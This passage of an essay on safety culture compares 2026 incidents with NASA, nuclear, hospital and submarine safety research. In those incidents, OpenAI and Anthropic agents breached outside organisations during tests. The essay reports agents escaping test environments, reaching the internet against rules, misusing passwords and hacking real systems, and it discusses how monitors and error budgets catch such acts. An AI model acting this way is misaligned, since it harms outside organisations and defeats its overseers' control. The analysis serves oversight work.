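OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Kwon also supported compulsory reporting of breaches, which exposes a company to more risk than an apology does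 because it could be penalised for later delays.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic and Meta had this problem too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that both companies said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

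The delay of up to three months may have occurred because nobody at Anthropic noticed the breaches until July. In that case, the company could not have disclosed them earlier, but its monitoring was poor. If somebody had noticed them sooner, the failure was closer to OpenAI's. Either way, Anthropic published the incidents when the public was already asking what other agents had done, so its decision is little evidence of whether it would have disclosed them without that attention.

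On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped cyber tests run by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident. This disclosure is a modestly good sign because it came after the first wave of publicity, when Anthropic could have hoped that people would stop asking.

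### How deep the changes went

| Response | Error fixed | Routine changed | Assumption abandoned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after Challenger | Redesigned the booster joint | Created a central safety office | No. A safe return still counted as proof, and doubters still had to prove danger |
| NASA after Columbia | Removed the foam that had hit the wing | Inspected shuttles in orbit | Partly. It stopped flights over foam that had done no harm |
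| Uber after Tempe | Kept emergency braking on | Restored the second staff member and monitored drivers live | Partly. It no longer relied on one attentive person, but soon sold the unit |
| OpenAI after the GPT-4o update | Withdrew the update | Added tests and let poor behaviour block a launch | In words. No clear public test yet |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Closed the flaws | Monitored internal tests and set a 30-minute limit | Partly. It reacted quite differently in September |
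| OpenAI after the Medicare breach | Told the government late | Promised immediate notice and reviewed old tests | Unclear. Most later notices came from the same review |
| Anthropic after its test incidents | Stopped the outside cyber tests | Paused riskier training | Unclear. No comparable later case |

All seven responses include a repair and some change of routine. They differ in what happened to the organisations' assumptions, and none of the organisations began to give one up before somebody had suffered harm. OpenAI probably now holds less firmly to the assumption that whatever agents do inside a test is a test result and not an incident. It seems to have largely kept a broader assumption, that it can discover new kinds of failure by having them and then repair the damage. David Robinson complained of this. In its review of the sycophantic update, OpenAI still expected real-world use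 to reveal problems that its tests had missed.

### Does it help to have humble leaders?

Robinson thought that AI companies needed humility, and psychologists have tried to measure it. In *Expressed Humility in Organizations*, Bradley Owens, Michael Johnson and Terence Mitchell (2013) developed a scale of nine statements that colleagues or subordinates use to rate a person, since arrogant people may think themselves humble. The statements cover whether people see themselves accurately, appreciate others' strengths and are willing to learn. One is about whether the person seeks feedback even when it is critical.

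A study in a large health services organisation found that teams with leaders rated as humble were keener to learn, and their members were more engaged and less likely to leave. *A meta-analysis of humble leadership* (Chandler and colleagues, 2023) combined many later studies and found that humble leadership was most strongly associated with followers' satisfaction with the leader and their participation in decisions. Participation could help a warning reach somebody with authority.

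The effect of humble leadership may depend on what staff expect of a leader. *Leader Humility and Team Creativity* (Hu et al., 2018) studied 72 teams at Chinese technology firms. Humble leadership was associated with more information sharing only in teams that attached little importance to rank. In teams that expected leaders to be powerful, members with humble leaders felt less safe speaking up. A chief executive who starts admitting mistakes in a company that admires certainty might at first seem weak.

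Most of this research relies on surveys, and people who like their boss may rate both the boss's humility and the team's work highly. Success could also make leaders more relaxed about admitting faults. The larger problem is that the studies mainly measure satisfaction, learning and performance, not whether a company postponed a launch or told a foreign government about a breach. A modest manager could still have approved the test on 27 June, and a manager need not be modest to follow the 30-minute rule. The research gives some reason to expect humble leaders to hear more bad news, but almost no reason to conclude that their organisations act on it.

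### Were the warnings as clear as they look?

It may be unfair to judge any of these organisations by warnings whose meaning became obvious only afterwards. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told an outcome judged it more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Investigators have the same problem because they start from the accident and trace the warnings that preceded it, whereas staff at the time also had many warnings that no accident followed.

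Suppose a company receives 100 alerts a year as worrying as OpenAI's of 27 June, and only one of them precedes a serious attack. People who hear about that one will think it was reckless to continue the test, although continuing would have done no harm the other 99 times. Stopping every time is still the better policy if each stop loses one day of work and an attack does damage equivalent to losing 1,000 days, because the company loses 100 days to avoid losing 1,000. A person on call who correctly judges that an alert is probably harmless could therefore still be wrong to continue the test.

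False alarms also have downsides that are easy to forget after an accident. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because a car that brakes unnecessarily is dangerous too. Experienced testers may well feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out to be harmless, though OpenAI has not published how often this happens. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' unease was therefore more defensible at the time than it now appears.

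Some warnings were strong even without hindsight. Before Challenger, NASA had usable evidence on the O-rings from 23 flights. All four flights with joints below 65 degrees had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 250. The engineers also had a physical reason to suspect the cold, which stiffens rubber, so the pattern was less likely to be one of the coincidences that turn up when people check many possible causes. On the evening before the launch, they mainly discussed the flights with damage, and the pattern was hard to see without the undamaged flights, which NASA also had data on.

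The observation at OpenAI in May was significant regardless of what happened later, because agents had also reached the internet when the company had forbidden it. Staff could recognise that a safeguard had failed without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, just as NASA staff could know that the tank was not supposed to shed foam without foreseeing the loss of Columbia. A breach of a limit that the organisation set in advance is a fairer basis for criticism than a warning that seems obvious only in hindsight. The alert of 27 June is a more doubtful basis, since staff running a hacking test expect some suspicious activity.

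Tests run after an incident can also overstate how well a fix works. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, the system alerted staff at a point in the records more than 30 hours before agents breached Hugging Face. But by then the company had studied those agents closely and made its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The September alert is better evidence, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. Still, one success does not show how many incidents the system misses or how many false alarms it raises.

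Investigators can limit the distortion by reading what people wrote before they knew the outcome. The Columbia board published emails and meeting records from while the shuttle was still in orbit, so readers can judge how strong the engineers' doubts were then. OpenAI has published no comparable record of how its staff decided to let the test continue on 27 June. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and state investigators may eventually obtain such a record.

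## Does a better culture mean fewer accidents?

With hindsight, investigators can usually find a poor culture behind an accident. A fairer test is to measure culture in many organisations, including those without accidents, and see whether the ones with better scores are safer. Researchers have done this for factories, hospitals and nuclear plants. Outsiders who rate AI companies have had to rely mostly on published documents.

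### How researchers measure culture

Most researchers use staff surveys. These measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Staff rate how strongly they agree that, for example, safety takes priority over production, and researchers average the answers for each team or site. Surveys are cheap and their results are easy to compare, but they reveal little about the assumptions that staff share. If everyone at the company with the coding agent assumes that an agent which passes its tests is safe, they may honestly give the company's testing the highest rating.

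Interviews can get closer to such assumptions. An interviewer might ask an engineer what she did the last time she had doubts about a launch, though she may be guarded if her manager arranged the meeting. Observers can notice habits that nobody thinks to mention, as the Berkeley researchers did on aircraft carriers, but this takes months, and people may be more careful in front of a visitor. Much AI work is also hard to observe because it happens silently on screens.

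Documents such as launch records can show who decided what and when, but they omit concerns that nobody wrote down and rarely show why someone withdrew an objection in a meeting. Other methods have different gaps, so a finding is more convincing when several methods support it.

### Safety climate and injuries

Studies of climate usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A negative correlation here means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries. A correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 is modest, since one measure then accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other (0.3 squared is 0.09). With a correlation of −0.3, if both measures followed a bell curve, about 60 per cent of workplaces with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 40 per cent of the rest.

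Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many earlier studies in *Workplace Safety*. Across 421 work groups, the correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.39, so climate accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. Across 27,639 individual workers, the correlation was only −0.14, and climate accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. Whether a particular person gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, and averaging over a group removes some of it.

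Groups under more work pressure tended to have more injuries, with a correlation of 0.33, though this came from only 103 groups. The link between workers' knowledge of safety and injuries was weak and could have been due to chance. These results suggest that telling people about hazards achieves little if they lack the time to act on what they know.

As in the surveys of corporate integrity, contented employees may distort the results, because the same people often rate the climate and report the injuries. But Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation for groups when the injury data came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when workers reported the injuries themselves (−0.21), although the second figure comes from only 63 groups. This bias therefore cannot explain the link with injuries, but it is a more serious problem for the apparently strong link between climate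 and safe behaviour, because nearly all the evidence on individuals' behaviour came from their own reports.

Official records have a different weakness, which is that many injuries go unreported. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites an audit suggesting that American employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research that found more under-reporting where the safety climate was poor. Suppose a factory with a good climate has 10 injuries and records 8, while one with a poor climate has 20 and also records 8. The two would look equally safe in the records, so the true link between climate and injuries may be stronger than the published figures indicate.

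### Do injuries change the climate?

Injuries may also make the climate worse. After a colleague breaks an arm, people may conclude that their managers neglect safety. A survey taken afterwards would show a correlation between poor climate and injuries even if the climate had not caused any.

Beus and colleagues separated studies by whether researchers measured safety climate or injuries first. In studies that surveyed staff and then counted later injuries, the correlation was −0.24, across about 450 groups. In studies that measured injuries first, it was −0.29, across 251 groups. With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance. Climate seems to predict later injuries, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Even this link may not be causal, since a factory with old machinery could have unhappy staff and frequent injuries year after year.

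The predictions also got weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed since the survey. An old survey may be of very little use to a company that reorganises its safety teams every year or two.

Newer research has not settled whether a better climate causes better safety performance. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital staff, reports a strong association between the two but leaves causation to be established by further research.

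The larger difficulty for AI is that these studies count ordinary workplace injuries, and catastrophes are too rare to study in the same way. Suppose a good culture halves a company's yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and researchers follow five companies with good cultures and five without for ten years. The chance that all five companies avoid a catastrophe would be 61 per cent in the first group and 36 per cent in the second. In more than a fifth of cases, neither group would have a catastrophe, and the researchers would see no difference between them even though a good culture had halved the risk.

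### American nuclear plants

Nuclear researchers face the same problem and study smaller, more frequent failures instead. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the national regulator, and Koves for the industry's safety institute. They used 2,876 responses from the summer of 2010 to compare each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in that year and the next.

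| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider problems | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
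| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*An asterisk marks a correlation that would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.*

Sites with better scores generally performed better. Of the 22 correlations for the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But some of the measures overlap, and 63 sites is a small sample. The correlation for unplanned shutdowns was −0.37, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57.

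Inspectors who already thought badly of a plant may have looked harder for problems there, but their opinions cannot have affected its water chemistry. Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Staff at a plant with unreliable equipment may lose faith in its managers, and much of that equipment will still be unreliable a year later.

In 2010, the culture score correlated with unplanned shutdowns but not with workplace accidents. Injury figures had also misled BP about major hazards before the Texas City accident. If ordinary injuries and major hazards have different causes, the extensive research on injuries is only a rough guide to catastrophes, and AI companies would do better to count near misses with their own systems.

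### Programmes to change culture

Experiments offer better evidence of cause. In one that the psychologist Dov Zohar published in 2002, supervisors at an equipment maintenance site received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, and the supervisors' managers saw the same figures. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. Minor injuries fell, and safety climate scores and earplug use rose.

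Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a programme in American veterans' hospitals that trained surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge one another. Yearly surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent in 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not. The study did not assign hospitals at random, so the trained ones may have differed in other ways, but deaths are a far more convincing measure than questionnaire answers.

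Other programmes have done less well. Eric Thomas and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 hospital units either to receive visits from executives who asked about safety or to carry on as before. Afterwards, nurses' average safety climate scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A comparison group can also show when an improvement has another cause. Intensive care units in Michigan combined culture training with a checklist for inserting tubes into large veins, and bloodstream infections fell by up to two thirds. When English hospitals copied the programme, infections fell steeply too, but the decline did not speed up after staff received the training, so it was probably part of a wider trend.

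Good experiments are scarce. In 2011 Elena Parmelli and colleagues searched more than 4,000 records for controlled evaluations of attempts to change culture in healthcare. Only two met their inclusion standards, and both had a high risk of bias. In a literature review for the NRC, PNNL, an American national laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain safety cultures.

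The two more successful programmes changed what people did every week or before every operation. This fits James Reason's emphasis on shared practices. It also fits the incentive view, because Zohar's supervisors knew their managers were looking at the figures.

### How nuclear regulators assess culture

The NRC issued a policy statement on professional conduct in 1989, after operators had slept in a plant's control room. It now infers a plant's culture partly from patterns in its inspectors' findings. Morrow and colleagues describe a maintenance worker who starts a job without an approved work order. The inspector records the breach and can also attribute it to a wider weakness, such as poor control of work. If inspectors attribute four or more findings to the same weakness within 12 months, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about it. The NRC carries out more inspections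 at plants with worse results and can ultimately order them to shut down.

This method relies on conduct rather than on what managers say, but it detects some problems better than others. The NRC also looks for plants where people are afraid to raise concerns. It had no open issue of this kind at any site at the end of 2010 or 2011, although staff at one site made 66 allegations to it during 2010. The allegations may have concerned other matters, or staff may have found it easier to go to the regulator than to their managers. The number of allegations is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

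The regulator's demands also have limits. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the NRC's 2011 policy statement encouraged plants to maintain a positive safety culture without requiring it. An older review for the NRC found it unclear what part regulators could play in fostering such cultures. Culture is harder to require than a repair, because inspectors can hardly order a plant's staff to trust their managers.

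### Ratings of AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent record of inspections, so raters mostly read what the companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 AI developers' public policies for managing catastrophic risks. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18.

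Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. The criteria cover whether leaders stress the importance of managing risk, whether the company takes steps such as training to build a risk culture, and whether staff can speak up safely. It makes sense to score leaders' tone and speaking up separately because a chief executive can warn the public about catastrophe while engineers at the same company keep quiet.

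On this scale, 10 per cent means that a document barely acknowledges the subject. A company with an excellent culture and a short policy would therefore score badly, and one with a fluent policy and frightened staff could score well. Stelling and colleagues recognise this problem, pointing out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores are useful for finding out what companies have promised, but they measure stated values much more than practice.

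The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues credited explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other raters also counted evidence such as safety research. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored Anthropic on a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

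The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. A panel of experts grades companies on public information and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+. The index's questions about whistleblowing are the most closely related to culture. As of July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the dispute over the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 illustrates that a published policy is weak evidence of whether staff feel safe.

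### What the EU code and outside auditors could add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes better evidence of a good culture. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples of what would indicate one. In such a company, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. The company also reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

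Two of the examples directly concern practice. In one, anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so. In the other, people use the internal reporting channels and managers act on the reports. Because these are only examples and the code sets no minimum result, a signatory has a lot of freedom to choose its own evidence.

Outside auditors could check that evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine whole companies, including how they make decisions about safety. Auditors would interview staff and read confidential records of how the company is governed and how it allocates computing power. They could then compare a company's claim that it puts safety first with the resources its safety teams received.

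The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would monitor fast-changing systems continuously and review slower-moving matters, including safety culture, periodically. They would also do an extra review after a serious incident or a major release. Culture may change quickly in a fast-growing company, so the periodic reviews would need to be frequent.

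### Measuring culture inside an AI company

A credible measurement would start with an anonymous survey run by outsiders. Managers would see results only for groups large enough to protect individuals. The survey should include contractors and people who have recently left, because those who found it hardest to speak up may have gone. The assessors should publish their questions and methods before they collect answers, so that nobody can later drop a measure because its results are unwelcome.

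They would then need to compare the answers with what happened to real warnings. They could pick 50 worrying events from the raw test logs and follow each one to a decision, noting how long it took, whether the wording became milder on the way, and whether anything changed. If they started from the company's own incident list, they would miss every warning that someone had dropped early. Counting the errors staff report would be a poor substitute, because better teams may report more of them.

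Assessors could also plant warnings as a drill. With the agreement of a few senior people, they might add a borrowed password to the log of a harmless test and see whether anyone reported it to someone who could stop a launch. If 30 out of 40 such warnings got through, the company's true rate of passing on warnings would probably be between about 62 and 88 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it measures how people act, so managers could not improve it by rewriting a policy.

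To find out whether a better culture makes AI safer, researchers would have to compare these results with later failures, such as agents gaining access to systems without permission. There are too few leading AI companies to compare usefully. With ten companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 before researchers could be reasonably confident that it was not chance. With 200 teams across those companies, a correlation of about 0.14 would be enough, provided all the companies used the same questions and counted failures in the same way.

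## What makes safety norms hold when no one is watching?

A planted warning is a good test of how staff behave because they do not know that anyone is checking. During an ordinary audit, people usually notice the auditor, and many behave better until the auditor leaves. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect.

### Hand hygiene with and without an auditor

Hospitals have measured the effect of being watched unusually well, because a soap or gel dispenser can record every use. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), by Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues, matched eight months of dispenser records from two hospital units with the movements of the hospital's hand hygiene auditors. Dispensers that an auditor could see recorded 3.75 uses an hour each, while those out of sight at the same time recorded 1.48. In the last few minutes before an auditor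 arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the difference was not just a result of auditors choosing busy moments.

The study counted how often staff cleaned their hands but not how often they should have, so it does not show that compliance tripled. The increase was in the hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

Later research mostly agrees. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, found that dispenser use on two transplant wards rose about 2.5 times in the room nearest the auditor, and that the effect lasted no more than an hour after she left. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* measures compliance more directly. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, human observers saw staff clean their hands on 64.7 per cent of the occasions that called for it. With no observer present, the figure from electronic counters was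 40.3 per cent.

Audit results can therefore reassure managers who should be worried. *Comparing traditional audits with electronic measurements* (Hayhurst, Gentry and colleagues, 2015) notes that British hospitals widely report compliance above 90 per cent, which leads managers to think they need not spend more on it. Most of these researchers worked for a supplier of hygiene products and had an interest in doubting the audits, but the independent studies give them some support.

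Suppose an AI company requires engineers to read how an agent obtained each passing result, and auditors sit in on 2 per cent of the decisions. Engineers follow the rule 90 per cent of the time when an auditor is present and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. The auditors therefore record 90 per cent compliance, but the true rate is 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 50, or 50.8 per cent. Auditing ten times as many decisions would raise the true rate only to 58 per cent, and the auditors would still record 90 per cent.

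Secret audits can help enforce safety norms, but they are hard to keep secret. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* found that hospital auditors struggled to stay unnoticed, and that people doubted the accuracy of their figures. AI companies can more easily check past work because much of it leaves an electronic record. An auditor could pick 200 past launch decisions at random and check whether anyone had opened the agent's log before approving it. If someone had done so in about half the cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Engineers who know that any decision may be checked later also have a reason to open the log every time, although some may learn to do so without reading it.

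Michael Gardam, senior author on the 2014 study, prefers to rely on staff's own commitment. According to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), he had for about six years encouraged staff at his Toronto hospital network to devise reminders, including pledges, posters and pancake breakfasts. Vaisman and several of his colleagues worked for the same network. If the wards they studied belonged to it, people there still behaved differently near an auditor after years of local effort.

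### Documentary proof on submarines

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, tries to ensure that unobserved work leaves proof behind. It began after Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to Congress after the Columbia accident, gives the Navy's best guess that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last maintenance period, the shipyard had tested 145 of her roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine.

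SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and allow the submarine to recover from flooding. For each job on those parts, workers must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record or the result of a pressure test, signed by the person responsible. An independent reviewer then checks it. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A welder working unobserved must therefore leave either a signed record or a gap that the reviewer should find.

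Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the complete file to a senior official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office attend, and neither office answers to the programme manager. Any of them can stop the certification until a problem is resolved.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost only one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine had sunk in the programme's first 50 years. Submarine design and training improved over the same period, so SUBSAFE cannot explain the whole fall in losses, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

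The Navy's submarine safety programme has failed in two ways, though neither led to the loss of a submarine. A review in the mid-1980s found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. By then the Navy had set up an independent safety office, and it now gives staff annual training that includes listening to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

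The other failure was fraud. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes how Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarines, falsified test results for 32 years. She passed more than 240 batches of substandard steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, which affected 30 submarines. An auditor reading her reports would have found them in order, but in 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that somebody had altered the test cards. Test records are therefore reliable evidence only if whoever writes them is honest, unless the testing machine sends its readings straight to someone who cannot change them.

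An AI company could apply the same rule to a few safeguards. If it claims that a test environment has no internet access, the launch file would have to include the network settings and the log of a blocked connection attempt, signed by the engineer who made it. Unlike a model card written a week after launch, these records would have to exist before the test could run, however experienced the team. The Navy also has an advantage over AI developers because it knows fairly well what keeps a hull watertight. SUBSAFE's methods could establish that a company had run every required test on a model, but not that these were the right tests.

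### Error budgets

Companies that run online services can use an error budget to decide in advance how much failure is too much. They set a target, such as having the service available 99.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Leaders agree beforehand what will stop when the budget runs out, which makes it a form of precommitment.

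*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model policy from Google for an imaginary game service. If the service overspends its error budget in any four-week period, the team halts all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and make at least one top-priority repair. The policy states that the halt is not a punishment.

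Under this policy, a developer has a reason to test carefully even when no one is watching, because an outage this week could block the feature she wants to release next week. The rest of her team has the same reason to ask how she tested her work. Evidence that the policy reduces outages comes mainly from the companies' own experience. Google Cloud (2018) reports that new software releases are among the top causes of its outages. It describes a freeze on new features as the usual response to a run of bad outages, but also as something of a last resort.

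*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget for AI agents, in which an agent's freedom to act without human review shrinks as the budget runs down. The idea is promising, but it counts violations of an agent's permitted scope against the same budget as cost overruns and ordinary failures. At a target of 99.9 per cent, the budget for a million decisions would be 1,000 errors. Unless the company weighted some errors more heavily, its agents could exceed their authority hundreds of times before being stopped.

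A better version would count worse incidents more heavily. Suppose the company with the coding agent allows ten points in any four weeks. A blocked attempt to use a password nobody gave the agent counts as one point, a successful attempt as five, and unauthorised contact with an outside system as ten. Once the agents reach five points, a person must approve any action outside their own workspace. At ten, the company stops new releases and unattended runs until someone from another team has confirmed the repair. Two successful uses of such passwords within four weeks would therefore stop a release, even if the agent's test scores were high.

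This budget would be easier to cheat than one for outages. Customers notice when a service is down, but nobody outside the company notices a borrowed password, and staff who lose a launch by reporting one have a reason to keep quiet. Software should therefore count violations wherever possible, though it can fail too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of faults in a working agent system, found 67 automated checks that had run for months without checking anything because their commands were empty. Its remedy is to break a rule deliberately and see whether the check raises an alarm.

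The comparison with downtime also has a limit, because a budget suits only incidents small enough to survive and learn from. One more minute of outage is usually about as bad as the last, so a company can sensibly accept some outage in exchange for new features, but the same reasoning does not justify accepting a few catastrophes.

### Authority to stop work

A rule that lets anyone stop dangerous work is useful when nobody has foreseen the hazard. On the aircraft carriers studied in the Berkeley research, even the lowest-ranking sailor had this authority. Workers on a Toyota assembly line have it too, and can pull a cord when they see a defect. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if the two of them cannot fix the problem in time. Pulling the cord takes little courage because it is an ordinary part of the job.

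Where stopping work is rare and expensive, the authority to stop can exist only on paper. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the formal right to stop a job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test of the well gave worrying readings, but the crew found an explanation that convinced them the readings were harmless. They therefore saw no reason to use that right and carried on with a project that was already behind schedule. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

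There is little good evidence that stop-work authority prevents accidents, partly because nobody can count the accidents that a stop prevented, but a company can count the stops. If no one has halted a test run in a year of frequent agent incidents, staff are probably either missing the hazards or afraid of the reaction. How managers treat the first person who stops a launch over a false alarm matters most, because everyone else will remember it. Kroll and colleagues propose giving organisations incentives to keep "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to excess.

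A company can also design the work so that stopping takes less courage. At a SUBSAFE certification, the process pauses for each participant's agreement, and withholding agreement is easier than interrupting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts goes further because someone has to justify continuing.

### Near misses and blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it.

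The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the regulator will usually not fine her or suspend her licence, though this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report mistakes that nobody saw, and the system has received well over a million reports.

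Voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is, since people choose what to send. They also achieve nothing unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The regulator already had the data it needed to see the danger. Investigators found that existing records contained more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

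AI companies have no body that collects reports of their near misses, as NASA does for aviation. Such a body could have warned other developers in the spring of 2026 that agents were escaping from test environments, without naming the company that first noticed. Trade secrets would complicate reporting, but a short warning about a misused password need not reveal how a company trained its model.

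Immunity for honest mistakes is part of what safety specialists call a just culture. James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people readily share safety information but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. In a common version by David Marx, an engineer who mistypes a setting has made an honest error, and her managers should console her and improve the form. One who skips a log because the whole team does needs coaching, and the managers should ask why skipping logs became normal. One who disables a monitor to meet a deadline, knowing what it protects against, has been reckless and deserves punishment. To tell these cases apart, managers can ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in her position.

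Somebody still has to decide which mistakes were reckless, often after an accident, when hindsight makes ordinary mistakes look reckless. Courts may also judge the same mistake differently. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported her mistake at once. The hospital dismissed her, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors stressed the warnings she had overlooked. Nurses' organisations feared that others would hide their mistakes.

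The management scholar Amy Edmondson came across the effect of such fear by accident. In a 1996 study, she expected to find fewer medication errors in hospital units with good leadership and teamwork. Across eight units, those with better-rated nurse managers instead recorded more errors, and recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. She then sent in an observer who did not know the error rates, and he found that staff in the better-rated units talked much more openly about mistakes. The better teams probably reported more of their errors, and there is no reason to think they made more.

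Eight units are too few to establish a general law, and openness may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that incident counts can seriously mislead. If one team at an AI company makes 20 errors and reports 16, and another makes 30 and reports 6, a manager who rewards low numbers will praise the team that made more errors. Edmondson's later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company linked psychological safety with learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors.

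### Speaking up at AI companies

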